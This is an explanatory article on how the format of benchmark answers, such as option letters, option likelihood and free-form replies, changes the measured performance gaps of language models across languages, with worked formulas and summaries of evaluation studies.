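# How answer format changes measured language gaps in language models: option letters versus written answers

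## What is a language gap, and how are a model's answers scored?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, such as an answer to a question, by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. Developers train these models on far more text in English than in any other language, and the models usually answer questions better in English than in most other languages. The language gap is a model's score in one language, usually English, minus its score on equivalent questions in another. A model that answers 80% of a test correctly in English and 70% in Swahili has a gap of ten percentage points.

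The definition requires equivalent questions because, if the Swahili questions were harder than the English ones, the ten-point gap would reflect the questions as well as the model. Researchers therefore use a parallel benchmark, a test whose questions are the same in every language, usually because someone has translated them from English. But a bad translation lowers the score in the target language for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and a translated question about American constitutional law still tests knowledge of America.

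People measure language gaps because some users get worse answers than others. If someone asks about a medicine in Yoruba and gets a worse answer than an English speaker would, they usually have no way of noticing. A hospital or school that wants to use a model in Yoruba needs to know whether the model is good enough in that language, and an English score can't establish that. Developers acknowledge that such gaps exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states, "Output quality varies by language." The size of the measured gap depends partly on what the model has to produce in the test and how the evaluator marks it.

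### One question, five ways of scoring it

A test might ask "Which organ pumps blood around the body?" in English and "Kiungo gani husukuma damu mwilini?" in Swahili. The correct answer is "heart", or "moyo" in Swahili. A multiple-choice version adds wrong options, called distractors. The options could be (A) liver ("ini"), (B) heart ("moyo"), (C) kidney ("figo") and (D) stomach ("tumbo").

Some scoring procedures use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens instead of the text it writes. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and each can be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. A common English word is often one token, while a word from a low-resource language (one with little text available for training) tends to break into several. After any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Evaluators usually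 work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, which is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a text several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

In letter scoring, the model sees the question, the four labelled options and a closing cue such as "Answer:". Only the label it picks counts, and the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 25%. Evaluators have two ways to determine which label the model picked.

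One method uses the probability of the first token, so the model doesn't write anything. The evaluator runs the model once over the prompt, looks up the log-probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and takes the highest as the answer. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.45, "A" 0.20, "C" 0.15 and "D" 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The evaluator records B, which is correct. The procedure is the same for the Swahili and English prompts. It always produces an answer, even when the model was unlikely to write any of the four letters. If "B" had a probability of only 0.02 and the other letters had less, the evaluator would still record B.

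This means the method takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but the chosen letter can depend on details unrelated to the question. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used it to put survey questions about values to more than thirty models. They varied the language (eight European languages), the order of the options, the type of label (letters or numbers) and the last character of the prompt, which produced 5,760 versions of each question. The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most frequent answer in 59% of the versions on average, where picking evenly among the five options would give 20%. Some of that disagreement may come from differences between languages, and a model's answers may well vary more on an opinion than on a fact such as the function of the heart. Still, the letter with the highest probability is weaker evidence of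 a settled answer than it looks.

The other way is to read the letter from the model's written reply. The prompt is much the same, but often tells the model to give only the letter, and a program searches the reply for a label. "B" counts as correct, and so does "Jibu sahihi ni B" ("The correct answer is B") if the program can find the letter. A reply of "moyo" may earn nothing, although it names the right organ. This is a format failure, in which a response loses the mark because of its form, regardless of its content. Evaluators have to read the generated letter when a developer does not release log-probabilities, or when a model reasons before it answers, because the first token is then the start of the reasoning. The two versions of letter scoring can give different results for the same model and question. Labat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which first-token probabilities did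 not always match the answers that models wrote freely.

Option-likelihood scoring also uses probabilities, but the labels disappear. The prompt contains the question and no list of options. The evaluator attaches each option to the question in turn, and computes how probable the model finds its text. For an option made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ after a question q, the score is

log P(option | q) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

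The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The outcome now depends on the Swahili words themselves, although the model still writes nothing.

The result also depends on the length of the options. In an invented example, "ini" (liver) is a single token with a probability of 0.08, while "moyo" (heart) splits into "mo", with a probability of 0.10, and "yo", with a probability of 0.60 after "mo". The log-probability of "ini" is −2.53 and that of "moyo" is −2.30 − 0.51 = −2.81, so the model gets the question wrong. Many evaluators divide the sum by the number of tokens to remove the penalty on longer options. "Moyo" then scores −1.41 against −2.53 for "ini", and the model gets the question right. In English, where "heart" and "liver" are probably one token each, the division would change nothing. The choice between the two rules can therefore change the Swahili score without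 changing the English one.

A written answer with options shown uses nearly the same prompt as letter scoring. The model sees all four options but must write out the text of its choice, so "moyo" is correct and "B" alone is not. The model can copy the word from the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall the word or its spelling. But it still has to produce Swahili, and the evaluator has to compare two Swahili texts instead of two letters.

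For a free-form answer, the model sees only the question and answers in its own words. The evaluator then decides whether the reply agrees with a reference answer, here "moyo". Requiring an identical string is too strict, because it would reject a correct reply such as "Moyo ndio unaosukuma damu mwilini" ("It is the heart that pumps blood in the body"). It would also reject "heart", which is harder to score because the model knows the fact but has answered a Swahili speaker in English. Someone testing knowledge might accept that reply, while someone testing a Swahili help line should probably reject it. In practice, evaluators use either a surface-match metric, which compares the characters or words of the two texts and not their meaning, or a model judge, a second language model that decides whether the two texts mean the same thing.

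### How letters became the default

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it scored many multiple-choice tests by option likelihood rather than by letter. Robinson and Wingate argued in 2023 for showing the options with labels instead because, as Labat and colleagues recount, models scored higher that way on several standard tests. By then the most widely used knowledge test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), already had labelled options. It has about 14,000 English questions in 57 subjects, from astronomy to law, each with four options.

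Option letters suit multilingual tests mostly for practical reasons. An evaluator who knows no Swahili can still grade a "B". A letter test needs only translated questions and a small scoring program that works for every language. A free-form test would also need reference answers that allow for synonyms and inflections in each language, and someone to check them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set the pattern that others followed. To get a first idea of how GPT-4 performed outside English, OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure Translate to machine-translate MMLU into 26 languages. Each prompt contained three solved examples before the question, and the model had to choose the letter of the right option. The questions and options were in the target language, but OpenAI kept the word "Answer" and the letters A to D in English. The model therefore had to read Swahili, for example, but not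 write it, so any difficulty it had writing answers in Swahili could not affect its score.

GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu, so its language gap was 7 points for Swahili and 23.5 for Telugu. OpenAI emphasized that GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of the 26 languages than earlier models did in English. This compares a new model with older ones, so it doesn't measure the language gap. GPT-3.5, one of those older models, scored about 70% in English. GPT-4 could score 71% in another language, beating GPT-3.5's English score, and still be more than 14 points below its own English score.

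Machine translation tends to widen the measured gap, while option letters tend to narrow it, because errors in the translated questions make the test harder in every language except English. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of Telugu's 23.5-point gap comes from GPT-4 and how much from Azure Translate.

Later benchmarks tried to improve the translations but largely kept the same answer format. OpenAI hired professional translators for MMMLU, a new version in 14 languages, which it released in 2024. Singh and colleagues published Global-MMLU the same year, covering 42 languages with a mixture of professional translation, corrections by volunteers and machine translation. They also asked annotators which questions in a sample require knowledge of a particular culture, and found that 28% did, with a strong skew towards North America and Europe. Even with perfect translation, a model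 may do worse on such questions in Swahili without being any worse at the things Swahili speakers ask about.

MMLU-ProX, from Xuan and colleagues (2025), is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English test with up to ten options per question and more problems that need several steps of reasoning. One language model translated the questions, another revised the translations, and human experts checked them, which produced the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Having ten options lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 10%. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may take several paragraphs in the target language, but the evaluator's program scores only the final letter. A model that writes its reasoning in broken Swahili still gets full marks if the letter is right.

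### What laboratories report now

Anthropic now includes Global-MMLU in its regular tests. Its September 2026 system card reports average accuracy across the 42 languages of 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 93.6% for its predecessor Claude Fable 5, 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic announced a newer model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the September card is a good example of what a laboratory now publishes about languages.

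The gap looks small on these figures. Anthropic does not report an English score alongside the average, but no score can exceed 100%, so the average gap is at most about six points for Fable 5.1 and about eleven for Sonnet 5. The true gaps are presumably smaller, because English scores on MMLU fall short of 100%.

An average over 42 languages is a poor guide to the score in any one of them. If a model scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last, its average would also be 94.0%. There is no reason to think that Fable 5.1 scores that low in any language, but the published average does not rule it out. Such a low score is most likely in the languages with the least training text. The 42 include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and anyone deciding whether to use the model in one of these needs its score in that language.

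Anthropic also reports 93.0% for Fable 5.1 on MILU, a multiple-choice test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Telugu. This average also includes English, and Anthropic does not show the English score separately. MILU draws much of its material from exams held in India, and its questions differ between languages, so even separate scores would not strictly measure a language gap. But MILU avoids the American and European bias of translated MMLU, and it may be the more useful test for a buyer in Hyderabad.

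Anthropic does not specify how it obtained the models' answers in its account of the multilingual results. It does specify that the models ran at the highest effort setting, without tools, and with "adaptive thinking", which lets a model reason in writing before it answers. That practically rules out scoring by the first token. Both tests are multiple-choice, so Anthropic most likely read a letter from each generated reply. Labat and colleagues complain that this information is also missing from many papers and technical reports that use multiple-choice questions.

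## How can choosing a letter make a language gap look smaller?

A model that picks a letter at random whenever it doesn't know the answer will get some of those questions right by chance. It guesses on more questions in the language where it knows less, so guessing raises that language's score more and narrows the gap.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among n options on the rest. It gets all the known questions right, and one in n of the others:

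letter score = k + (1 − k)/n.

If the model knows a share k₁ in English and k₂ in another language, subtracting one score from the other gives

letter gap = (k₁ − k₂) × (1 − 1/n).

If a model guesses at random among n options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the gap in its scores equals the gap in its knowledge multiplied by 1 − 1/n. This factor is 0.50 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows 80% of the answers in English and 60% in a language B. With four options, it scores 0.80 + 0.20/4 = 0.85 in English and 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70 in B. The gap in scores is 15 points, although the gap in knowledge is 20.

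A model that can rule out some distractors guesses better than this. If it can always rule out two of the three in both languages, it scores 0.90 and 0.80, and the gap is only 10 points. If it can do so only in English, the scores are 0.90 and 0.70, and the gap is 20 points again.

In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, with five options, to simulate medical examinations. They state that it assumes the examinee has no partial knowledge, never eliminates an option, and guesses evenly among all five.

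Language models favor some options over others when they guess. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, collected the first-token probabilities of the options from 189 models on 31,554 questions. They could estimate a model's ability from its wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking of models closely matched the ranking based on all answers (a rank correlation of 0.943, where 1 is a perfect match). This wouldn't be possible if the wrong answers were random guesses. Some wrong options attract models of a particular ability, and some models favor particular positions in the list. A model drawn to a wrong option can do worse than chance. If the model in our example got only 10% of its unknown questions right, it would score 0.82 and 0.64, a gap of 18 points.

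The formula still explains much of the effect of changing the number of options. It predicts that going from two options to three lowers a model's score by (1 − k)/6, and going from three to four lowers it by only (1 − k)/12. Weaker models should therefore lose more, and lose most at the first step. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, found this pattern in most of the weaker models as it added distractors one at a time. The strongest models lost about the same amount at each step, which guessing can't explain. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between five and eleven options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on math problems. This is unsurprising, since by the formula a model that knows 90% of the answers would lose only about one point.

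### What changes when the model has to write the answer

Without options to choose from, a model gets few marks by luck. It can also lose marks on questions it knows. Let g be the chance that it writes a known answer intelligibly and in the right language, and m the chance that the scorer then accepts it. The score becomes

free-form score = k × g × m.

Suppose our model has g = 0.98 in English and 0.80 in language B. With a perfect scorer (m = 1), it scores 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 in English and 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.480 in B. A more realistic scorer might accept 95% of the good English answers and 80% of the good answers in B, perhaps because it handles B's word endings badly. The scores then fall to 0.745 and 0.384.

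| Invented example | English | Language B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model knows | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| Letter score, guessing among four options | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 |
| Letter score, two distractors always ruled out | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| Free-form score, perfect scorer | 78.4% | 48.0% | 30.4 |
| Free-form score, imperfect scorer | 74.5% | 38.4% | 36.1 |

Of the final 36.1-point gap, 20 points come from knowledge, 10.4 from writing and 5.7 from scoring errors. The 20 points reflect the difference in what the model has learned. For people who need usable answers in language B, the relevant gap is 30.4 points, which combines knowledge and writing, because they can't use an unintelligible answer even if the model has learned the right one. The remaining 5.7 points are measurement error and don't affect users.

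The split between writing and scoring depends partly on the order of the calculation. If we apply the scoring errors before the writing errors, scoring accounts for 8 points and writing for 8.1. Ratios avoid this problem because they can be multiplied in any order. The model's score in B is 51.6% of its English score, which is the product of 0.75 for knowledge, 0.82 for writing and 0.84 for scoring.

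The model also simplifies by using the same k for both formats, although recognizing an answer is often easier than recalling it. Scores fall when researchers remove the options, and in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) the size of the fall varied by chatbot and language. The product k × g × m also leaves out wrong answers that a lenient scorer accepts. These work much like lucky guesses and narrow the gap if the scorer is equally lenient in both languages.

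### When the effect disappears or reverses

Letter scoring doesn't always give the smaller gap. Suppose a program extracts the letter from the model's written reply, and it finds no letter in a quarter of the replies in language B. The score in B falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, and the letter gap grows from 15 points to 32.5, which is larger than both the gap in knowledge and the free-form gap with a perfect scorer. Actual failure rates can also differ by language. In *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had a format-failure rate of 2% in English and 19% in Bengali. Scoring by the first token avoids the problem because it always yields a letter.

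The free-form gap can also be smaller than the letter gap if the model loses many marks in every language. If g × m is the same in both languages, the free-form gap is (k₁ − k₂) × g × m. With four options, this is smaller than the letter gap whenever g × m is below 0.75. A very strict scorer can make it tiny. If the scorer accepted only a tenth of the good answers in each language, our model, with its original values of g, would score 7.8% and 4.8%. We could learn almost nothing about the model from that three-point gap.

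*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) reports a small gap between low scores. Models answered free-form questions in 31 languages, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer after some cleanup. The gap is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages. It isn't strictly a language gap, because the main questions differ from language to language. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct had a gap of only 8.0 points, against 48.8 for GPT-4o, but its average score was 2.5%, against GPT-4o's 34.0%, so its smaller gap is not good evidence that it is fairer across languages.

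Letter scores have a higher floor than written-answer scores, at chance level, which can hide differences in the same way. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares testing a model's grammar by reading its probabilities directly with testing it by prompting. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, accuracy was 22.8 points higher with the direct method than with prompting in the languages with the most resources, but only 3.5 points higher in those with few or none. The direct method was already close to chance in the languages with few or no resources, so prompting had little room to do worse.

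A model can score 100% on the letter test in both languages and still have a large free-form gap. This would happen if our model knew every answer in both. With the same values of g and m as before, its free-form scores would be 93.1% and 64.0%, a 29-point gap that is not caused by any difference in knowledge.

A test therefore has to be moderately difficult to reveal much. Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) show this in *XLGoBench* with puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as ranking the players in a tournament from its results. They gave four models the same kinds of puzzle in seven languages at 20 levels of difficulty. As the puzzles got harder, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero in every language, but it often fell later in English, so the gaps appeared at intermediate levels. They report the largest gap along the fitted curves, which avoids relying on an uninformative level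 of difficulty but describes the worst case rather than what a typical user would meet.

### Correcting for guessing

Teachers have worried about lucky guesses for a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 21 ways of scoring such questions and trace the standard correction to Holzinger in 1924. A student who guesses among n options is wrong n − 1 times for every time they are right. The number of wrong answers, W, therefore suggests how many of the right answers, R, were luck:

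corrected score = R − W/(n − 1).

On a test of 100 questions with four options, our model gets 85 right and 15 wrong in English, so its corrected score is 85 − 5 = 80. In language B it gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so its corrected score is 70 − 10 = 60. The correction recovers the 20-point gap in knowledge. If the model answers every question, its corrected score as a fraction is (a − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), where a is its accuracy and n is the number of options. This is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a perfect score.

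The correction works here because we built the scores on its assumption that every wrong answer is a failed blind guess. Kanzow and colleagues list the usual objections, which are that students often have partial knowledge and that some errors have other causes, such as copying an answer onto the wrong line. Both matter for language models. If our model rules out two distractors, the correction lowers its scores from 90% and 80% to 86.7% and 73.3%, giving a gap of 13.3 points instead of 20. Format failures can make the gap too large instead. If the evaluator counts the unreadable replies in language B as wrong answers, the correction lowers 52.5% to 36.7% and the gap grows to 43.3 points, because it treats those replies as failed guesses and subtracts points for lucky guesses the model never made.

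The correction also does not change the order of the scores on a single test, provided the model answers every question. Similarly, in Pink and colleagues' simulations of examinations, the same students passed under plain and corrected scoring once the pass mark had been adjusted to match. Correcting a four-option test multiplies every language gap by 4/3, so the language with the largest gap still has the largest gap. The correction is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, or a letter test with a free-form one. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses a similar adjustment to combine multilingual tests, with a baseline of 25% for four options and zero for generated answers.

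An examiner can also announce the penalty for wrong answers beforehand and let students leave questions blank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 models, and the resulting ranking was similar to the one by plain accuracy. But Command-R+ often declined to answer, while the GPT models rarely did. If a model were more cautious in one language than in another, the language gap measured this way would partly reflect that difference in caution.

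If blind guessing were the only complication, a score corrected for it would stay the same however many options a question had. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested this on Korean spelling by having models find the one misspelled sentence in lists of 4 to 100. On the harder version, Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score fell from 0.98 with four options to 0.86 with a hundred, while HyperCLOVA X Think's fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The gap between the two models grew from 8 points to 65. This compares models, not languages, but it shows that a four-option test can make a large gap look small even after the correction.

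### Does adding options help?

An obvious remedy is to offer more options, since the factor 1 − 1/n approaches 1 as n grows, but it is hard to find additional answers that are really wrong. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) took 12,000 Turkish questions with five options each and added five more options to each question, taken from other questions on the same subject. A language model chose the additions from a list of candidates and had to choose five even if none was suitable.

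In September 2026 Bayram ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 981 of these questions in both versions. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. The guessing formula predicts a fall of only 0.8 points, because a model that scores 93.7% guesses on few questions. The scores corrected for chance are 92.1% and 81.2%, but they would be equal if guessing explained the whole fall.

The model got 115 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and in 102 of those cases it picked a borrowed option. Some of these options were arguably correct. For example, if a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the answer is "lizard", then "trout" from another zoology question is also correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that a keyword search had flagged as negative in this way, and by 5.9 points on the others. Two native Turkish speakers also checked a sample of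 200 questions from the full set. One marked 47 of them as having more than one defensible answer and the other marked 31, with another 25 left unresolved. These counts are rough because the checkers weren't subject specialists and Bayram reconciled their records using each other's answers.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even the 5.9 points are far more than we'd expect from guessing, and some of the new options may have been good distractors. Bayram also shuffled the options when adding the new ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more options from the effect of reordering them.

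Translators would carry a flawed option into every language of a parallel benchmark. If the flaw is a second correct answer, a model mostly loses marks on questions it would otherwise answer correctly, and there are more of these in English. Badly chosen extra options could therefore narrow the measured language gap, even though they were added to reveal it.

### Points, ratios and chance-corrected scores

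So far we have measured the gap as a difference in percentage points. Other measures can rank the same results differently, as in the following example of two hypothetical models taking a four-option test.

| | English | Language B | Gap in points | B as a share of English | The same share, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 75% | 15 | 83% | 77% |
| Model Q | 50% | 41% | 9 | 82% | 64% |

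Model P has the larger gap in points. The plain ratio puts the two models almost level, but correcting the ratio for guessing makes Q clearly more unequal, because random guessing would earn half of Q's English score. Comparing errors makes P look more unequal again, since it makes two and a half times as many mistakes in language B as in English, while Q makes only about a fifth more.

Correcting for chance can also change which of two gaps is larger if the tests have different numbers of options. A 15-point gap with four options becomes 20 points, while a 17-point gap with ten options becomes 18.9.

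Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page for developers gives each model's Global-MMLU score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score, without correcting for chance. For Yoruba, the figure is 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The page omits the English scores, so readers can't calculate the gaps in points or correct them for chance. For example, if Haiku scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would be 78.3%, and the corrected ratio would be 82%. Fable's gap in Yoruba can't exceed 1.5 points. But Anthropic leaves out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score, which could affect a gap this small.

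Researchers comparing dozens of languages often want a single number for how unequal a model's scores are. Two common choices are the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, point out that both can be small even when the gaps between languages are large. Of the seven models they tested, even the one with the lowest Gini coefficient had an average gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its mean score. A model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect result on either index. Scoring by option letter lowers both indices further, because guessing raises the mean score and narrows the spread between languages.

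Another approach is to estimate a model's underlying ability in each language and compare the estimates. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does this for questions that don't depend on a particular culture. Every model had higher estimated ability in English than in any of the 13 other languages. The gap averaged 0.79, and was 0.44 for Chinese and 0.37 for French. Such estimates can account for how hard each question is, but a gap of 0.79 on an ability scale means little to someone deciding whether to use a model in their own language.

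The choice of measure can also change which languages seem to need the most help. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) divide each score by the score they would expect from a typical model on that task in that language. They estimate the expected score from the results of many models, which also lets them rank the languages. Haitian Creole was among the ten best-served languages by plain average score, but dropped to 34th once they adjusted for test difficulty. The only test that included it was XCOPA, which has just two options per question and on which models generally score highly.

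## Do printed options help weaker models more than stronger ones?

If options help most where a model knows least, letter scoring will raise a model's scores most in its weaker languages and shrink the measured gap between languages. We can test part of this claim by comparing weaker and stronger models in the same language. The result may not carry over from weak models to weak languages, because a weak model lacks knowledge in general, while a strong model may know a fact but be unable to read or write it in Yoruba.

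Lucky guesses raise weaker models' scores more than stronger models', so the useful question is whether weaker models gain more from printed options than they would from guessing alone.

### Larger and smaller models on the same questions

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. All 12 models answered the same 2,576 questions from three medical tests, once with four options and once with none. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the written answers with the answer key. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points.

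The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple-choice scores make smaller models look closer to larger ones than they are. They are right, but guessing alone would produce almost exactly this change. Guessing among four options shrinks a gap to three quarters of its size, so a 10.1-point lead with options should be about 13.5 points without them.

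| Smaller and larger model | Lead with options | Lead without options | Lead without options, as guessing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.4 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 3.7 Plus | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| MedGemma 4B, 27B | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

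The prediction is within a point for four of the pairs, but it is too low for the Qwen models and too high for the Llama models. If we correct the multiple-choice scores for guessing, the strongest and weakest of the 12 models lose almost the same amount when they have to write their answers. GPT-5.6 Luna falls from 86.4% to 65.9%, a loss of 20.5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B falls from 50.4% to 30.1%, a loss of 20.3. Without the correction, their multiple-choice scores are 89.8% and 62.8%, which makes Llama's loss look much larger than Luna's.

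The two MedGemma models, which Google trained specially for medicine, had the largest losses, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. MedGemma 27B scored higher than Mistral Large 3 with options (86.1% to 84.9%) but lower without them (48.5% to 57.1%). Two models from one developer are weak evidence, but how a model was trained may matter as much here as how capable it is.

Guessing explains the change in the gap much better than it explains the fall in scores. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 63.2%, about 19 points below the actual average of 82.3%. Either the options helped the models in some way besides allowing blind guesses, or the models lost points on the free-form test for questions whose answers they knew.

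### What the options give away

Options can reveal the answer even to a model that hasn't seen the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the list alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a dataset built partly to remove such shortcuts.

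Some of the cues are easy to spot. In a biology question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six components and is much longer than the others. In a chemistry question about a change in entropy, the correct option is "0", while all nine wrong options include the unit J/K. Wrong options written by a language model may make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional options in MMLU-Pro, and the trained model scored 41% on that benchmark, slightly more than on MMLU, despite the lower chance level.

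These figures measure how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can exploit such cues may not do so when it also sees the question.

Stronger models seem to be better at finding clues in the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and standard textbook knowledge, which suggests that most didn't depend on having memorized the tests. If stronger models get more out of the options in this way, that would offset some of the advantage weaker models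 get from guessing.

Options can also show a model that it has made a mistake. When Gemma 3 27B answered the entropy question without options, it calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone, not the requested total. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model that sees them has reason to reread the question. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually try to solve the problem first, then start again or check the options one by one if their answer isn't listed. A second attempt helps most if the model can find its error.

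Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tried to find out at what stage the options affect a model's score. They used six tests in which a model answers questions about a video. In one condition the model answered without options, and a second model, which never saw the video, picked the option closest to that answer. If options only made answers easier to mark, this matching should restore the full multiple-choice score.

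Matching the open answers to the printed options recovered about half of the points lost without options. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 79.5% over the six tests with options, 53.8% when a Claude model graded its open answers, and 67.3% when a second model matched those answers to options. The matching was imperfect, since the second model found no suitable option for 5 to 13% of the answers, depending on the test.

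Piercy and colleagues also tested three agents, systems that search through a video in several steps before they answer. They showed each agent the answer options only after it had finished searching. All 18 resulting scores (three agents on six tests) came within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score. The agents evidently didn't need the options to find the relevant parts of the video, but benefited from them when choosing an answer.

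The weaker systems in this study did not consistently gain more from printed options. The agent Deep Video Discovery had the lowest multiple-choice score on Video-MME v2, 45.0%, and lost 13.8 points when it had to write its own answers, while Gemini on its own lost 24.6. On Perception Test, the same agent again had the lowest multiple-choice score but lost the most, 21.6 points against 17.0 for Gemini.

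### Weakening a single model

Two models differ in much besides ability, including their training data and how their developers taught them to answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, avoided this problem by damaging one model and comparing it with the original. They pruned Qwen3-8B by removing half of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers prune models to make them cheaper to run. The test had 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each question came with a passage containing the answer.

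The researchers scored the model in three formats and divided each drop in accuracy by the format's original accuracy above chance. The average result was 0.05 for option-likelihood scoring, 0.10 for written answers with options shown, and 0.21 for free-form answers. For example, option-likelihood accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of about 0.05 of its original 65 points above chance. This is better evidence for the premise than the medical study, because the options reduced the weakened model's losses by more than guessing would.

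The pruned model could still choose from the options many of the answers it could no longer write. The first token of these answers typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next tokens. A model that always writes the top-ranked token would miss them, but listing four options removes most of the competing tokens.

Easy distractors could produce the same pattern, so Wen and colleagues repeated the test with the three wrong answers spelled most like the correct one. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.1%, a loss of 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 in the original test. But both sets came from the answers to other questions, so even the harder distractors may have been less tempting than those a human examiner would write.

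Accuracy on written answers was 46.9% without a list of options, 75.8% when the prompt listed the correct answer with three distractors, and 42.2% when it listed only the distractors. The list therefore helped by including the correct answer, not by showing what an answer should look like.

The protection disappeared in Qwen3 models below 8 billion parameters, where pruning hurt option-likelihood scores at least as much as free-form ones. Size can't fully explain this, because Phi-3-mini is also small and did show the protective effect. But a model has to retain some knowledge of an answer to recognize it. Apart from lucky guesses, options may therefore help most when a model has partial knowledge, and do little when it has almost none.

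### Can we trust the free-form scores?

A grader that wrongly rejected many free-form answers would make the options look more helpful than they are. Chandak and colleagues tested several grading methods and recommend one they call answer matching, in which a model judge is given the reference answer.

They measured agreement with the correct verdicts by Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

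π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree. If one grader accepts a share p of the answers and the other a share q, and m is the average of p and q, then the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². Perfect agreement gives π = 1. The correction matters because if 70% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything will agree with the truth 70% of the time, but its π will be −0.18.

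Difficult math problems made a good first test, since a program can check the answers by fixed rules. The model under test was Qwen2.5-7B.

| How the evaluator decides whether the model is right | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the free-form answer with a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the free-form answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades the free-form answer without a reference | 0.72 |
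| The model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| The model chooses from the list of options | 0.26 |
| Option-likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

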